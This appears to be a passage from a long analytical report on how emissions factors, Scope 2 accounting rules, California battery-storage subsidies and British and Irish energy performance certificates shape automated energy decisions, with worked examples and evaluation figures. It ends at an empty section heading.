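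Data suppliers have taken sides in this dispute. WattTime, a non-profit organisation, supplies marginal emissions data. Electricity Maps, a company that sells grid data, supplied the marginal figures that *Let's Wait Awhile* rejected and has since published a series of articles on the problems with marginal signals. The title of one, which *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity* (2025) cites, says that optimising with a marginal signal "may not reduce" the user's carbon footprint. This can be true even when the signal is perfect. Moving 100 kWh from hour A to hour B cuts emissions by 30 kg but adds about 10 kg to the user's footprint if it is calculated with averages.

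A single factor of either kind also fails when the shift is large. *A Cherry-Picking Approach to Large Load Shaping for More Effective Carbon Reduction* (2026) argues that the effect of moving several megawatts can be found only by modelling how the electricity market would run its plants with and without the move, including the limits of the transmission lines. One block of flats is too small to need this. But if 100,000 homes each move 1 kW in response to the same signal, the total is 100 megawatts, and the spare wind in hour B may run out before they have all switched on.

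Long-run factors suit decisions that last. The heat pump in the earlier example uses 3,600 kWh a year, perhaps for fifteen years, and power companies will build and close many plants in that time. Suppose the long-run factor is 0.10 kg per kWh, the average is 0.15 as before, and the short-run marginal factor is 0.40:

| Factor used | Heat pump emissions (kg a year) | Saving over the gas boiler (kg a year) | Carbon price at which it beats insulation (per tonne) |
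|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run marginal, 0.10 | 360 | 1,800 | £314 |
| Average, 0.15 | 540 | 1,620 | £367 |
| Short-run marginal, 0.40 | 1,440 | 720 | £2,200 |

The heat pump emits less than the boiler in all three rows. But software that uses the short-run factor would almost never choose the heat pump over insulation, because it calculates the heat pump's lifetime emissions as if today's gas plants will always supply its electricity. The long-run factor's weakness is that it depends on the planning model's assumptions about future construction. If the model assumes the government will meet its clean power targets, the factor will be low even if the government is likely to miss them. The British government both sets such targets and publishes long-run factors for appraising its own policies.

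Some operating decisions are long-lasting too. If thousands of water heaters run at midday every day for years, developers have more reason to build solar farms, and a short-run emissions factor leaves out that effect. The short-run factor still seems more suitable for a controller that makes a new choice each day, but a fixed timer setting is more like a retrofit.

Averages are the sensible choice for accounts that must add up. In the two-hour example, multiplying everyone's electricity use by the marginal factors gives 10,000 × 0.40 + 10,000 × 0.10 = 5,000 kg, although the power stations emitted only 4,000 kg. The *Cherry-Picking* paper also accepts averages for accounting, but not for deciding a day ahead when to use electricity. Problems arise when a company gives its controller the same factor it uses in its accounts, which is tempting because the controller's savings then appear in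 the annual report.

### Location-based and market-based accounts

Companies mostly follow the GHG Protocol's rules, which divide emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers direct emissions, such as those from a gas boiler (WattTime, 2025). Scope 2 covers purchased electricity, steam, heat and cooling, and Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, which would include the embodied carbon of a retrofit.

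GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes the two methods that the rules have required since 2015. The location-based method multiplies a company's electricity use by the average emission factor of its local grid. The market-based method assigns emissions according to the electricity the company has chosen to buy. A company can show this choice with certificates, each representing a quantity of electricity from a particular source, such as a wind farm.

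A company can compare its electricity use with its certificates over a whole year (annual matching) or for each hour (hourly matching). Suppose an office uses 1,000 MWh a year, 600 by day and 400 by night, and buys 1,000 MWh of solar certificates. The grid's average emission factor is 0.20 kg per kWh. Unclaimed electricity, which accountants call the residual mix, has a factor of 0.30 because other customers have already claimed much of the clean power.

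| Method | Reported emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Location-based | 200 |
| Market-based, annual matching | 0 |
| Market-based, hourly matching | 120 |

The last row assumes that the certificates cover every daytime hour. The 400 MWh surplus can't count towards the night, so the office reports 400 MWh at 0.30. The office can therefore report anything from zero to 200 tonnes for the same electricity use.

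None of the three figures shows whether the purchase reduced emissions. If the solar farm would have kept running without the office's money, the certificates changed very little. Some specialists therefore want claims to depend on new clean power stations, a condition they call incrementality.

### The dispute over hourly matching

In 2025 the GHG Protocol proposed that large organisations should match their certificates to their electricity use hour by hour, and that the electricity should come from places that could plausibly deliver it to them. Smaller organisations could keep annual matching, and companies without hourly meter data could use standard usage profiles. Supporters say annual matching lets companies claim to run on solar power at night. They also expect hourly matching to make clean power more valuable when it is scarce, which would raise the value of storage and flexible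 demand. Opponents worry about costs and missing data, and fear that stricter rules would drive buyers out of the voluntary market for clean power.

According to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026), 22% of the 909 people and organisations that rated hourly matching supported it, while 70% gave it little or no support. Only 12% of companies were in favour, compared with 81% of the 21 data and software providers, which is unsurprising because companies would have to pay for the extra data and the providers could sell it to them. Academic respondents, who had less money at stake, were almost evenly split (48% in favour and 45% against). Companies made up nearly half of those who gave a rating, so the overall figure depends heavily on who chose to respond.

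The large buyers disagree too. S&P Global Energy's *ET Highlights* (2026) reports that Meta matches its total global use each year, while Google aims for clean power around the clock. pv magazine's *Keeping the GHG Protocol an engine of corporate PPA growth* (2026) describes Google as a strong advocate of matching by time and place. In the same article, Mike Nolan of Schneider Electric, which advises companies on buying renewable power, argues that most of these companies lack the staff and software for hourly data, and that most markets are not ready. An open letter published by the Clean Air Task Force (CATF, 2026) says the proposed rules would make zero Scope 2 emissions harder to reach, and presents this as a strength because a claim of zero would then mean more.

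The market for hourly certificates is growing but still young. Google's *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* reports that trading on a marketplace in the Mid-Atlantic region of the United States grew by 437% in the year after its first auction in October 2025. Prices were higher in the evening, which fits supporters' argument that hourly trading shows when clean power is scarce. However, Google has taken part in every monthly auction, so the prices partly reflect one committed buyer's demand. Google also helped set up a fund that pays five large certificate registries to add hourly tracking. By November 2026 one had met its technical targets, and Google expected the others to finish in early 2027.

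### The Scope 2 revision in late 2026

Companies still report under the 2015 guidance, and the hourly rule is only a proposal. After the consultation, the protocol's Independent Standards Board discussed a compromise on 14 July 2026. The meeting record, GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), says a large majority in an informal poll favoured developing two separate market-based metrics. One, "Three Pillars", would count only clean power that is matched in time, located nearby and new. The other, "Market Expansion", would keep annual matching with broad geographic boundaries or none. The board has not decided whether companies would have to report both, either or only the first.

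The final standard has also been delayed. GHG Protocol (2025) planned to publish it by the end of 2027. GHG Protocol (2026) announced in July that it would merge its corporate standards with ISO 14064-1, the International Organization for Standardization's equivalent, and consult on the combined text in the second quarter of 2027. Mondaq's *GHG Protocol Announces ISO Partnership To Develop Unified Carbon Accounting Standards* (2026) puts the new estimated publication date in the last quarter of 2028. Trellis, a sustainable business publication, reported that the expert group drafting the Scope 2 rules would reconvene in September 2026 to work through the comments.

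New corporate climate standards may make hourly figures public sooner. Wright (2026), in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*, reports that the Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate targets, will require major electricity users to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation in each hour. A company could comply even if the match it disclosed was poor.

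For a building controller, the two proposed metrics would reward different behaviour. Under "Market Expansion", the timing of electricity use would not affect reported emissions. An office with enough certificates would report zero however much electricity it used, so saving energy would reduce only its bills and the number of certificates it had to buy. Under "Three Pillars", if the solar farm in the office example qualified as new and local, moving 10 MWh from night to day would cut reported emissions by 3 tonnes. On a sunny grid with spare solar power, actual emissions would probably fall too. But if the daytime hours had the marginal factor of hour A and the night hours that of hour B, actual emissions would rise by 3 tonnes.

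The location-based proposal could cause the same problem. Under it, companies would use the most precise average factor that is free, public and from a credible source, broken down by time of day where possible. Moving electricity use from hour B to hour A doesn't change the reported total under an annual factor, but with hourly averages the company would report a saving of 10 kg for a move that adds 30 kg.

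The GHG Protocol is also developing a separate impact statement, in which companies would estimate how their actions and investments changed emissions. If the rules required marginal factors, a shift from hour B to hour A could appear as an increase in emissions. The rules would also need to specify which estimate to use, since companies could otherwise choose the data supplier that made their actions look best. Until such a statement exists, a company that reports with annual factors cuts emissions by 30 kg for every 100 kWh it moves from hour A to hour B, but its Scope 2 total does not improve.

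## Batteries that cut bills and raised emissions

A battery controller chooses between hours like A and B every day, and its owner usually wants the choice that lowers the electricity bill. California has measured the results for hundreds of owners in its Self-Generation Incentive Program (SGIP), which subsidises energy equipment on customers' premises with money collected from all electricity customers. The state set up the program in 2001 to relieve shortages at peak hours, and a 2009 law shifted its focus to greenhouse gases. Since 2011 it has also subsidised batteries installed without solar panels or another generator. In 2016 the batteries probably lowered their owners' bills, but they raised emissions.

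### How a battery lowers a bill

A business's electricity bill often has two parts that a battery can change:

Bill = Σ (pₜ × Gₜ) + D × max(Gₜ)

Gₜ is the electricity the building takes from the grid in hour t. It equals the building's own use, plus what goes into the battery, minus what comes out. The price pₜ follows a time-of-use tariff, and D is the demand charge for each kW of the month's highest hourly draw. The scheduler looks for the cheapest timetable the battery can physically follow. Some schedulers are little more than timers, while others forecast the building's demand and search thousands of timetables. Not all of them are AI, but any automated method of lowering this bill can have the same problem.

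Round-trip efficiency is the energy a battery gives back divided by the energy used to charge it. At 74%, a battery that takes in 10 kWh returns 7.4 kWh. If electricity costs 15 cents per kWh at night and 30 cents in the afternoon, the owner pays $1.50 to charge the battery and avoids buying $2.22 of electricity, saving 72 cents.

Reducing demand charges can save much more. Take an office that draws 100 kW for one hour on ten afternoons a month and never more than 80 kW otherwise. A battery that supplies 20 kW in those ten hours cuts the month's peak to 80 kW, which saves $300 if the demand charge is $15 per kW. The battery delivers 200 kWh over the month but needs about 270 kWh to recharge, so it wastes 70 kWh, worth about $10. At 0.45 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, the waste adds about 32 kg of emissions. The owner saves about $290 overall, and the formula doesn't include the emissions.

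### The emissions break-even

The carbon calculation has the same form as the one for prices, with short-run marginal emissions factors in place of the tariff. At 74% efficiency, charging with 10 kWh and discharging at a time when the factor is the same 0.45 kg per kWh gives:

10 × 0.45 − 7.4 × 0.45 = 1.17 kg added

If the battery charges when the factor is 0.20 instead:

10 × 0.20 − 7.4 × 0.45 = −1.33 kg, a saving

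In general, a battery cuts emissions only if

(factor at discharge) ÷ (factor at charging) > 1 ÷ efficiency

The ratio must exceed 1.35 at 74% efficiency and 2.27 at 44%. In the second example, a battery with 44% efficiency would add 0.02 kg, because 0.45 is only 2.25 times 0.20.

Under a time-of-use tariff, the owner saves money whenever the ratio of prices exceeds the same threshold. The bill and the emissions therefore fall together only if the tariff is high in the hours when the marginal emissions factor is high. If similar gas plants respond to demand day and night, the emissions ratio stays close to 1 and the battery raises emissions however well it follows the tariff. If the battery charges when the grid has surplus solar power, the marginal factor at charging is zero and even a very inefficient battery cuts emissions.

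### California's batteries in 2016

Itron's *2016 SGIP Advanced Energy Storage Impact Evaluation* (2017), prepared for the programme's administrators, covered 716 battery projects with a total capacity of about 49 megawatts (MW). About half were in homes, but businesses, schools and other non-residential sites had 96% of the capacity. The 83 largest projects, which the programme paid partly according to their performance, had an average efficiency of 74%, compared with 44% for the smaller non-residential projects.

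Much of that difference came from batteries standing idle while their cooling and electronics kept drawing power. For example, a battery might return 8 kWh from each 10 kWh charge and use another 1.2 kWh a day for cooling and electronics. Its efficiency would be 71% if it charged once a day, but 50% if it charged once every five days. Itron calculated that many of the projects with efficiencies between 40% and 50% would have reached 60% to 80% without their idle losses.

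The evaluators compared each site's emissions with and without its battery, using a marginal emissions factor for each 15-minute interval of the year. The 329 non-residential projects added 726 tonnes of carbon dioxide, 441 from the large projects and 285 from the small ones. In the sample behind these totals, emissions rose at 176 of 181 small projects and 66 of 78 large ones. Data from homes were too poor for an estimate.

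The batteries' timing was poor but still helped. Charging losses and standby use raised electricity consumption by 4,672 MWh. If a gas plant emitting 0.40 kg per kWh had supplied all of that, and the timing had made no difference, emissions would have risen by about 1,870 tonnes. On that assumption, discharging at dirtier hours offset about three fifths of the increase.

The evaluation's foreword, which sets out proposals from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), attributes the increase mainly to "rate designs that are misaligned with peak marginal GHG hours". The projects' measured behaviour supports this. Nine large projects on a time-of-use tariff with no demand charge discharged mostly in the tariff's peak hours. In several months they raised their sites' peak demand, which cost them nothing. Small projects, most of which faced demand charges, discharged briefly to cut a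 peak in demand and recharged straight away. They lost money on energy but saved more on the demand charge.

The peak prices were also at the wrong times. On one summer day that Itron examined, high supply costs were concentrated between 5 and 8 p.m., but the tariff rewarded discharging just as much from noon onward. The batteries charged less when the grid was discarding surplus renewable power than they did in other hours. Their operators generally had no information about marginal emissions to respond to.

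The programme's rules also relied on proxies. To qualify, a battery needed an efficiency of at least 69.6% in its first year. The large projects met this threshold on average but still raised emissions. The rules also required some home batteries to discharge fully 52 times a year. Many sat idle as backup power for much of the year and otherwise cycled to meet this requirement, whether or not anyone benefited.

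### The same batteries with three objectives

To separate the effect of the objective from that of the equipment, the evaluators simulated 223 of the non-residential batteries three times. The software had perfect knowledge of each month's demand and prices. It minimised the customer's bill in one run, the cost of supplying the electricity in another and carbon emissions in the last. The evaluators then scaled the results up to the whole programme:

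| Objective | Customers' bills | Supply costs | Carbon dioxide (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest bill | −$4.9 million | +$20,000 | +1,419 |
| Lowest supply cost | +$20.8 million | −$5.1 million | −448 |
| Lowest carbon | +$28.4 million | +$50,000 | −18,804 |

The same batteries could therefore raise emissions by 1,419 tonnes or cut them by 18,804 tonnes, depending on what the software minimised. Every simulated battery, even the least efficient, could cut emissions when the software minimised carbon, but nearly all of them raised emissions when it minimised bills, whatever their efficiency.

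The simulated increase from perfect bill-cutting is about twice the 726 tonnes that the evaluators measured, as one would expect if a better optimiser does more harm when it has the wrong objective. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the simulated total is scaled to include homes and the measured one excludes them.

Running the batteries to minimise carbon instead of bills would have lowered emissions by about 20,200 tonnes and cost customers $33.3 million, or roughly $1,650 a tonne, which businesses would be unlikely to pay voluntarily. Yet supply costs would have risen by only $30,000, or about $1.50 a tonne. Most of the customers' loss would therefore have been extra payments under the tariff rather than extra spending on power stations and transmission lines. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the supply costs exclude local distribution networks, which demand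 charges help to pay for.

### New tariffs, new rules and an emissions signal

The regulator changed the tariffs first. In 2017 it approved a new peak period of 4 to 9 p.m. for San Diego Gas & Electric, with especially low rates at times in spring when a solar surplus was likely. The state's other two large private utilities had similar proposals pending.

Changing the rules for the batteries themselves took longer. According to Verdant Associates' *2023 SGIP Impact Evaluation* (2025), evaluators first found a net reduction in emissions across the whole programme in 2020, which implies that the programme's batteries did not cut emissions overall in 2017, 2018 or 2019 either.

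In August 2019 the CPUC approved emissions requirements for the programme's storage budget. It ordered the administrators to publish a digital signal giving the marginal emissions factor, so that control software could respond. Projects that completed their applications on or after 1 April 2020 count as new and have different requirements from "legacy" projects. The CPUC also set enforcement standards and told the evaluators to report on each developer's whole fleet of batteries. The programme aims to cut emissions by 5 kg for each kWh of battery capacity.

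WattTime estimates the signal from real-time wholesale prices and other data. A high price usually means that a less efficient gas plant, which burns more fuel per kWh, is running. A price near zero often means that solar or wind power is in surplus. WattTime also forecasts the signal for the next 72 hours so that a scheduler can plan ahead.

Results improved over the following years. Home batteries had already cut emissions by an average of 4.3 kg per kWh of capacity in 2019, and the reduction grew with each evaluation, reaching 17.3 kg in 2023. Batteries at other sites still raised emissions in 2020, but cut them by 2.6 kg per kWh in 2021, 3.5 kg in 2022 and 5.1 kg in 2023, which was just above the target.

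By 2023 the programme included 45,857 storage projects with a total capacity of 1,727 MWh. Together they saved about 19,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The evaluation's summary gives 19,094 tonnes and its detailed table gives 18,791, but the difference is small given that the evaluators sampled only 5% of the home batteries.

However, one of the energy figures looks wrong. According to the evaluation, the home batteries discharged 5,498 MWh and saved 14,127 tonnes of emissions. That is 2.6 kg per kWh discharged, far more than even a coal plant emits. The 5,498 MWh probably covers only the sample. Scaling it up by capacity gives about 108,000 MWh and a plausible saving of 0.13 kg per kWh.

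### Where the improvement came from

Home batteries began to cut emissions in 2019, before the rules for new projects applied, so the emissions signal probably wasn't the cause. The batteries also didn't appear to be following the signal in 2023. Among the sampled home batteries with solar panels, 64% mainly stored solar power for the household's own use, 30% mainly responded to time-of-use prices, and the rest were on standby or little used. Verdant Associates recommended that the CPUC consider requiring stand-alone batteries to follow the signal or real-time prices, so evidently many did not.

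Charging from solar panels made the largest visible difference to emissions. Home batteries charged from solar cut emissions by over 19 kg per kWh of capacity in 2023. Stand-alone home batteries added 5 kg, and home batteries with panels that charged overnight instead added 2 kg. At non-residential sites, batteries with solar cut emissions by about 14 kg and stand-alone batteries by 3 kg.

The benefit comes from when the battery charges, not from the panels themselves. The household could otherwise export the solar power that the battery stores at midday, so charging still adds to what the grid must supply. But the marginal emissions factor is low at midday because there is so much other solar power. In the 2016 data, Itron found no discernible difference between non-residential batteries with and without solar, because those with panels tended to discharge in the sunny hours.

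A tax rule was probably one reason owners charged their batteries from their solar panels. A battery qualified for a federal tax credit only if it took at least 75% of its charge from on-site renewables. California's programme also gave priority to projects that met this condition without claiming the credit. Congress has since removed the federal condition, so future owners may have less reason to charge at midday.

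Moving the peak price to the evening also helped, but not enough. Stand-alone home batteries discharged in the expensive evening hours as intended, but still raised emissions because they charged overnight. Some tariffs encourage overnight charging by offering cheap electricity at night to owners of electric cars, so a tariff that supports one climate policy can work against another in the same house.

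Better efficiency may have mattered more than the focus on timing suggests. Average efficiency was about 84% by 2023, which lowers the break-even ratio from 1.35 to 1.19. The large projects of 2016 lost 3,692 MWh, so at 74% efficiency they discharged about 10,500 MWh. At 85% efficiency, they would have needed about 1,800 MWh less electricity to discharge the same amount. At 0.40 kg per kWh, that would have avoided over 700 tonnes of emissions, more than the 441 tonnes they added. The saving would be smaller if the busiest batteries were already more efficient than average, as seems likely. Efficiency also cannot explain everything, because stand-alone home batteries still raised emissions in 2023.

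The grid and the method of measurement also changed. More solar power lowers the midday emissions factor, which reduces the calculated emissions of a battery that charges at midday, even if its schedule stays the same. The programme also pays for generators such as fuel cells and gas turbines, and Verdant Associates attribute much of the variation in the generators' results to revised assumptions behind the emissions signal. Those revisions could have affected the battery results too. The *2021-2022 SGIP Impact Evaluation* (Verdant Associates, 2024) tracks the signal's average from 2020 to 2022, but separating these causes would require calculating emissions for the same battery schedules using several years' factors.

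The evaluators did not divide the improvement between these causes. The evidence suggests that solar charging was the main cause in homes, and that evening prices and better equipment also contributed. The signal probably had little direct effect on daily schedules there, though the 2019 rules may have helped indirectly by requiring new home batteries to be at least 85% efficient over a single cycle and their owners to be on an approved tariff.

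### What bill-cutting still leaves undone

By 2023, a home battery that minimised its owner's bill would also have cut emissions. For a sample of homes, Verdant Associates compared what the batteries actually did with three simulated objectives. The results are for each kWh of battery capacity over the year:

| Schedule | Carbon dioxide saved | Utility costs saved | Bill savings |
|---|---|---|---|
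| Actual | 17 kg | $18 | about $16 |
| Lowest bill | 31 kg | about $28 | $22 |
| Lowest utility cost | 62 kg | $80 | less than actual |
| Lowest emissions | 65 kg | about $27 | less than actual |

Minimising bills would have nearly doubled the carbon saving, but still achieved less than half of what was possible. The main reason is that the tariff sets one price for the whole evening peak, while marginal emissions vary widely during that period. If marginal emissions are 0.30 kg per kWh at 5 p.m. and 0.50 kg at 8 p.m., waiting until 8 p.m. to discharge 10 kWh avoids another 2 kg of emissions. The owner's bill is the same either way, so software that minimises only the bill will not necessarily wait.

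The figure of 31 kg is also less reliable than it looks, because many schedules have the same lowest bill and the simulation happened to favour discharging near the end of the peak. Another program could produce the same bill with quite different emissions. The simplest improvement would be to minimise the bill first and then use the emissions signal to choose among the cheapest schedules, at no cost to the owner.

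The simulation allowed batteries with solar panels to charge only from those panels, which ruled out the overnight charging that raised emissions in practice. It therefore doesn't prove that the new tariffs made lower bills compatible with lower emissions. It also assumed 90% efficiency and perfect knowledge of each day's demand and sunshine, so part of the gap between 17 kg and 31 kg comes from better equipment and forecasts rather than from trying harder to save money.

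Minimising utility costs would have achieved about 95% of the greatest possible carbon saving, along with by far the largest cost saving. In the 2016 simulation, it achieved only about 2% of the possible carbon saving. One reason may be that the 2023 cost figures include an explicit price on greenhouse gases. If so, minimising costs also cuts carbon partly because the analysts had already counted emissions as a cost. Even so, a well-designed price could achieve most of what a separate carbon signal would.

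Actual batteries also left much of their capacity unused. On a typical summer weekday, home batteries with solar discharged about 42% of their capacity, and many stopped once they had covered the household's own demand. In a state programme that pays customers to help in emergencies, participants discharged 53% of capacity on event days, compared with 37% normally, and exported the excess to their neighbours.

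Some of the unused capacity is kept for backup power. In 2017, Itron pointed out that backup power was not one of the programme's stated goals. But in 2019 the CPUC created a separate budget for vulnerable households in areas at high risk of wildfire, where power cuts can be dangerous. A battery kept full in case of a power cut saves no carbon, but it does what that budget paid for. Verdant's simulation allowed for this by keeping batteries at least 35% charged.

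The subsidy was expensive if judged only by its benefits to the grid. At 2023 rates, a home battery would save utilities about $170 per kWh of capacity over ten years, while the programme paid between $180 and $1,000 per kWh. The battery would also save about 0.17 tonnes of carbon per kWh of capacity over the same period. If carbon were the only goal, even the lowest payment would be more than $1,000 per tonne saved.

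### The claim about Texas

A similar claim is that 92% of Texas's grid batteries raised emissions in 2023. These large batteries earn money from the wholesale market rather than by lowering a building's bill. The figure is close to California's in 2016, when emissions rose at 242 of the 259 sampled projects, or 93%. Wholesale prices track supply costs better than retail tariffs do, but a battery can still profit when similar gas plants are running as it charges and discharges. Some batteries also earn money by standing ready or smoothing out brief changes on the grid, which uses energy without shifting much of it to hours when it would replace dirtier generation.

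WattTime has used evidence from both states to argue for marginal emissions signals, which it supplies, so it gains if battery owners decide they need them. It also prepared the emissions factors for California's 2023 results. The Texas figure may still be right, but WattTime's interest is a good reason to ask how the calculation works and whether anyone without a commercial interest has repeated it.

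The percentage also doesn't show how much each battery changed emissions. If 92 batteries each added 1 tonne and the other eight each saved 20, then 92% would have raised emissions, but together the batteries would have saved 68 tonnes. A short-run calculation also leaves out any solar farms that developers build because batteries will buy their surplus power. Even so, an existing battery that fails the break-even rule adds carbon now, though it may help get solar farms built later.

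## Choosing retrofits by energy ratings and predicted savings

A household can reprogram a battery when its tariff changes, but a retrofit lasts for decades. In Britain, many retrofit decisions are based on the rating on a home's energy performance certificate (EPC). Private landlords in England and Wales generally need at least an E to let a home, and Inside Housing's *Government delays EPC reforms to second half of 2027* reports that social landlords must reach C by 2030.

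### From survey to band

An assessor visits the home and records its dimensions, age, wall type, insulation and heating system. For an existing home, a method called Reduced Data SAP (RdSAP) fills in what the assessor can't see, such as how quickly heat passes through a wall of that type and age. *EPC Accuracy Research Project* (Few, Godoy Shimizu and colleagues, 2026), a University College London study for the government, gives the example of an extension. Unless the owner can prove otherwise, the assessor treats its walls as the same age as the original house, even if the builders insulated them well.

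The Standard Assessment Procedure (SAP) estimates the number of occupants from the home's floor area and assumes standard heating hours and hot water use. It calculates the energy needed for heating, hot water, fans, pumps and fixed lighting, and leaves appliances and cooking out of the rating. It multiplies the amount of each fuel by a fixed price and converts the total into a score, normally between 1 and 100, which falls into a band from A (best) to G. Band C, the target in several government policies, runs from 69 to 80 (Leather, 2023, *Understanding the EPC*).

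For homes with low or moderate costs, recent versions of SAP use roughly this formula:

Rating = 100 − 5.85 × annual cost ÷ (floor area + 45)

Cost is in pounds at SAP's fixed prices, and floor area is in square metres. A home of 80 square metres with a calculated cost of £600 scores 72, which is band C. If the calculated cost rises to £700 when a heat pump replaces the gas boiler, the score drops to 67, which is band D. The home's emissions may have fallen by three quarters, as they did in the earlier example house, but the formula doesn't include emissions.

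Few and colleagues put the standard electricity price at almost four times the gas price, which is why a heat pump can raise the calculated cost. In the UK government's *Improving the energy performance of privately rented homes*, ministers accept that people who install heat pumps are "penalised for doing the right thing". Homes with older kinds of electric heating do even worse in the ratings. They use about half as much energy per square metre as gas-heated homes, partly because many are flats, yet they are often rated F or G.

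A change to the rating formula can also move a home between bands without any work on the building. *EPC Mirage* (2026) examines France's 2026 change to the factor that converts electricity into primary energy. The change moves 103,085 certificates out of the bottom two bands, 89.1% of them for electrically heated homes.

### Four measures in place of one

The government plans to replace the single rating in England and Wales with four measures. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Home Energy Model (HEM) methodology for assessing existing dwellings* (2026) sets out the proposals:

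| Measure | What it would cover | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Fabric performance | Demand for heating and cooling, with the same standard heating system in every home | C boundary close to the present one |
| Heating system | Modelled efficiency and emissions | Heat pumps always C or above, gas boilers never |
| Smart readiness | Solar panels, storage, smart controls | C requires a smart meter and probably solar panels |
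| Energy cost | Estimated annual bill | Pounds, with no band |

A heat pump could no longer lower the main rating, because the fabric calculation ignores the equipment a home has. But private landlords would have to meet the fabric standard and either the heating or the smart standard, whichever they chose. A landlord could therefore comply by insulating the walls and putting solar panels on the roof, while keeping the gas boiler.

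The new certificates are based on the Home Energy Model, which simulates a home in half-hourly steps rather than SAP's monthly ones, so it can give credit for using electricity at cleaner times. The department proposes a carbon factor that varies with the mix of power stations. This seems to be an average factor, so it would have the weaknesses of one. The model will still assume standard occupants, and it also assumes that the home is well built and every retrofit correctly fitted. As a partial check, assessors could record a heat-loss figure estimated from smart-meter and temperature data, but only voluntarily and as supplementary information.

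None of this had appeared on certificates in England and Wales by late 2026. The government had planned to launch the reform that October, but in March it postponed the launch to the second half of 2027. In September the National Residential Landlords Association was still asking for an implementation plan in *Roadmap needed now to deliver 2030 rental energy targets*. Scottish certificates will rate heat retention, heating system and energy cost from 30 April 2028, though the dates need parliamentary approval, according to Landlord Knowledge's *Scotland halves EPC life to five years from 2028*. Loc (2026), in *Scotland reduces EPC validity period to five years from 2028*, reports that Scottish certificates will then last five years, while those in England and Wales remain valid for ten.

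### Certificates against smart meters

Landlords and councils may rely for a decade or more on a prediction that nobody has compared with a meter reading. Few, Manouseli and colleagues (2023), in *The over-prediction of primary energy use intensity by EPCs in Great Britain*, compared predicted with metered energy use in 1,374 gas-heated homes whose occupants had agreed to share smart-meter data. They measured primary energy per square metre and adjusted the model's figure to cover the same uses as the meter.

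Homes in bands A and B used about as much energy as predicted. Those in band C used 8% less than predicted, and the gap widened with each lower band, reaching 48% in F and G. The government study describes these worst-rated homes as predicted to use "50% more" than their meters show, which understates the error. The 48% is a share of the prediction, so for a home that uses 48% less than predicted, the prediction is about 92% above the meter reading.

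The government study finds little difference in metered energy use between homes in bands D to G, and slides from the Oxford Energy Network (2025) extend this to band C. A council that ranks homes by band is therefore relying on differences that mostly don't appear in their metered use.

The later study looked for causes of the gap in 674 gas-heated homes, which on average used 16.0% less energy than their certificates implied. The researchers recalculated energy use with the latest RdSAP version then available, the actual weather, occupants and thermostat settings, and improvements made after the survey, but this only reduced the gap to 10.9%. More than half of the reduction came from including those improvements. In homes with a new boiler the gap fell from 22.1% to 9.5%, while in other homes it hardly changed. A council could remove some of this error cheaply by linking certificates to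 boiler and insulation records, which the researchers show is feasible.

Some errors also cancel out in the total, so checking only the total would have missed them. The model predicted total summer energy use almost exactly, but the homes used 34% more gas than it assumed, and less electricity.

### Why poorly rated homes use less

Low temperatures in leaky homes don't seem to explain the gap, even if some people can't afford to heat as many rooms or keep them as warm as the model assumes. Few and colleagues found that homes in band G were on average 2.5°C colder than those in A and B, but SAP already assumes lower temperatures in less efficient homes, and the gas-heated homes they measured were warmer than SAP calculated. Putting the measured temperatures into the model would increase its predictions and widen the gap. According to the Smart Energy Research Lab's *SERL paper examines EPC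 ratings gap*, the pattern also remained in a subset of homes whose occupants resembled the model's.

Much of the error therefore seems to come from assumptions about the building. Old walls, roofs and floors lose less heat than RdSAP's default values imply, and new ones lose more. SAP also assumes that at least half the air in a naturally ventilated home is replaced every hour, although some homes let in less air than that. Underheating may explain more of the error in homes with conventional electric heating. These homes were slightly cooler than modelled and used 31% less energy than predicted, but the energy comparison covers only 43 of them.

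A household can't save energy it wasn't using. Suppose a certificate puts a band F home at 30,000 kWh a year and predicts 15,000 kWh after a retrofit to band C. If the home uses 48% less than predicted before the work and 8% less afterwards, its metered use falls from 15,600 to 13,800 kWh a year, a saving of 1,800 kWh instead of the predicted 15,000. This is a rough guide at best, because the two percentages come from different homes, not from the same homes before and after a retrofit.

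Thermostat data provide better evidence. *Are energy performance certificates a strong predictor of actual energy use?* (2023) used frequent readings to measure how long boilers ran to hold a steady indoor temperature, which removes much of the effect of people choosing colder rooms. The certificates still implied more than 3.5 times the saving that the readings supported for a move from the lowest category to the highest.

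### Ratings just above the line

When grants and targets depend on a band, a one-point gain can matter a lot in one home and not at all in another. Ireland's Building Energy Rating has fifteen bands, set by calculated energy use per square metre. Meles, Farrell and Curtis describe the government's goal of bringing half a million homes to B2 by 2030. The upper limit for B2 is 125 kWh per square metre, so a home that goes from 300 to 130 can't count towards the goal, though one that goes from 127 to 124 can.

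In *Bunching of residential building energy performance certificates at threshold values*, Collins and Curtis (2018) studied the energy ratings of Irish homes before and after retrofits. Unusually many homes were rated just on the better side of a grade boundary after the work, a pattern that was absent before it.

Hyland, Alberini and Lyons (2016), in *The Effect of Energy Efficiency Labeling*, found that the energy ratings of Irish homes bunched at grade boundaries, and concluded that assessors were lenient with homes close to a boundary. Owners and installers may instead know where the boundary lies and do just enough real work to cross it. Collins and Curtis estimated the distribution of ratings without the boundaries and found no evidence of illicit behaviour by assessors.

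The absence of bunching before the work supports their case less than it might seem to. An owner about to renovate has little use for a better rating, so even an assessor inclined to do favours would have had no reason to inflate it. The absence does count against the idea that assessors round every rating up.

Collins and Curtis found high rates of low-energy lighting among the bunched certificates. Fitting a few bulbs is a cheap and legitimate way to gain the last few units, but an assessor can easily record bulbs that aren't there, and an owner can easily remove them afterwards. In an earlier presentation, *Distortions in the distribution of BERs*, Collins and Curtis called lighting "manipulated" and hard to audit, and said it was difficult to tell good intent from bad. For homes that had just had a retrofit, small amounts of real work done to reach the boundary seem the likelier explanation.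 Settling the matter would take unannounced second visits, because a handful of bulbs changes the electricity bill too little to detect among the other differences between bills.

The distinction matters more for policing assessors than for the climate. Even if everyone is honest, a threshold steers money towards homes just below it. Retrofit software told to reach a rating band at the lowest cost would do the same, more thoroughly than any installer.

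### What the training data teach a model

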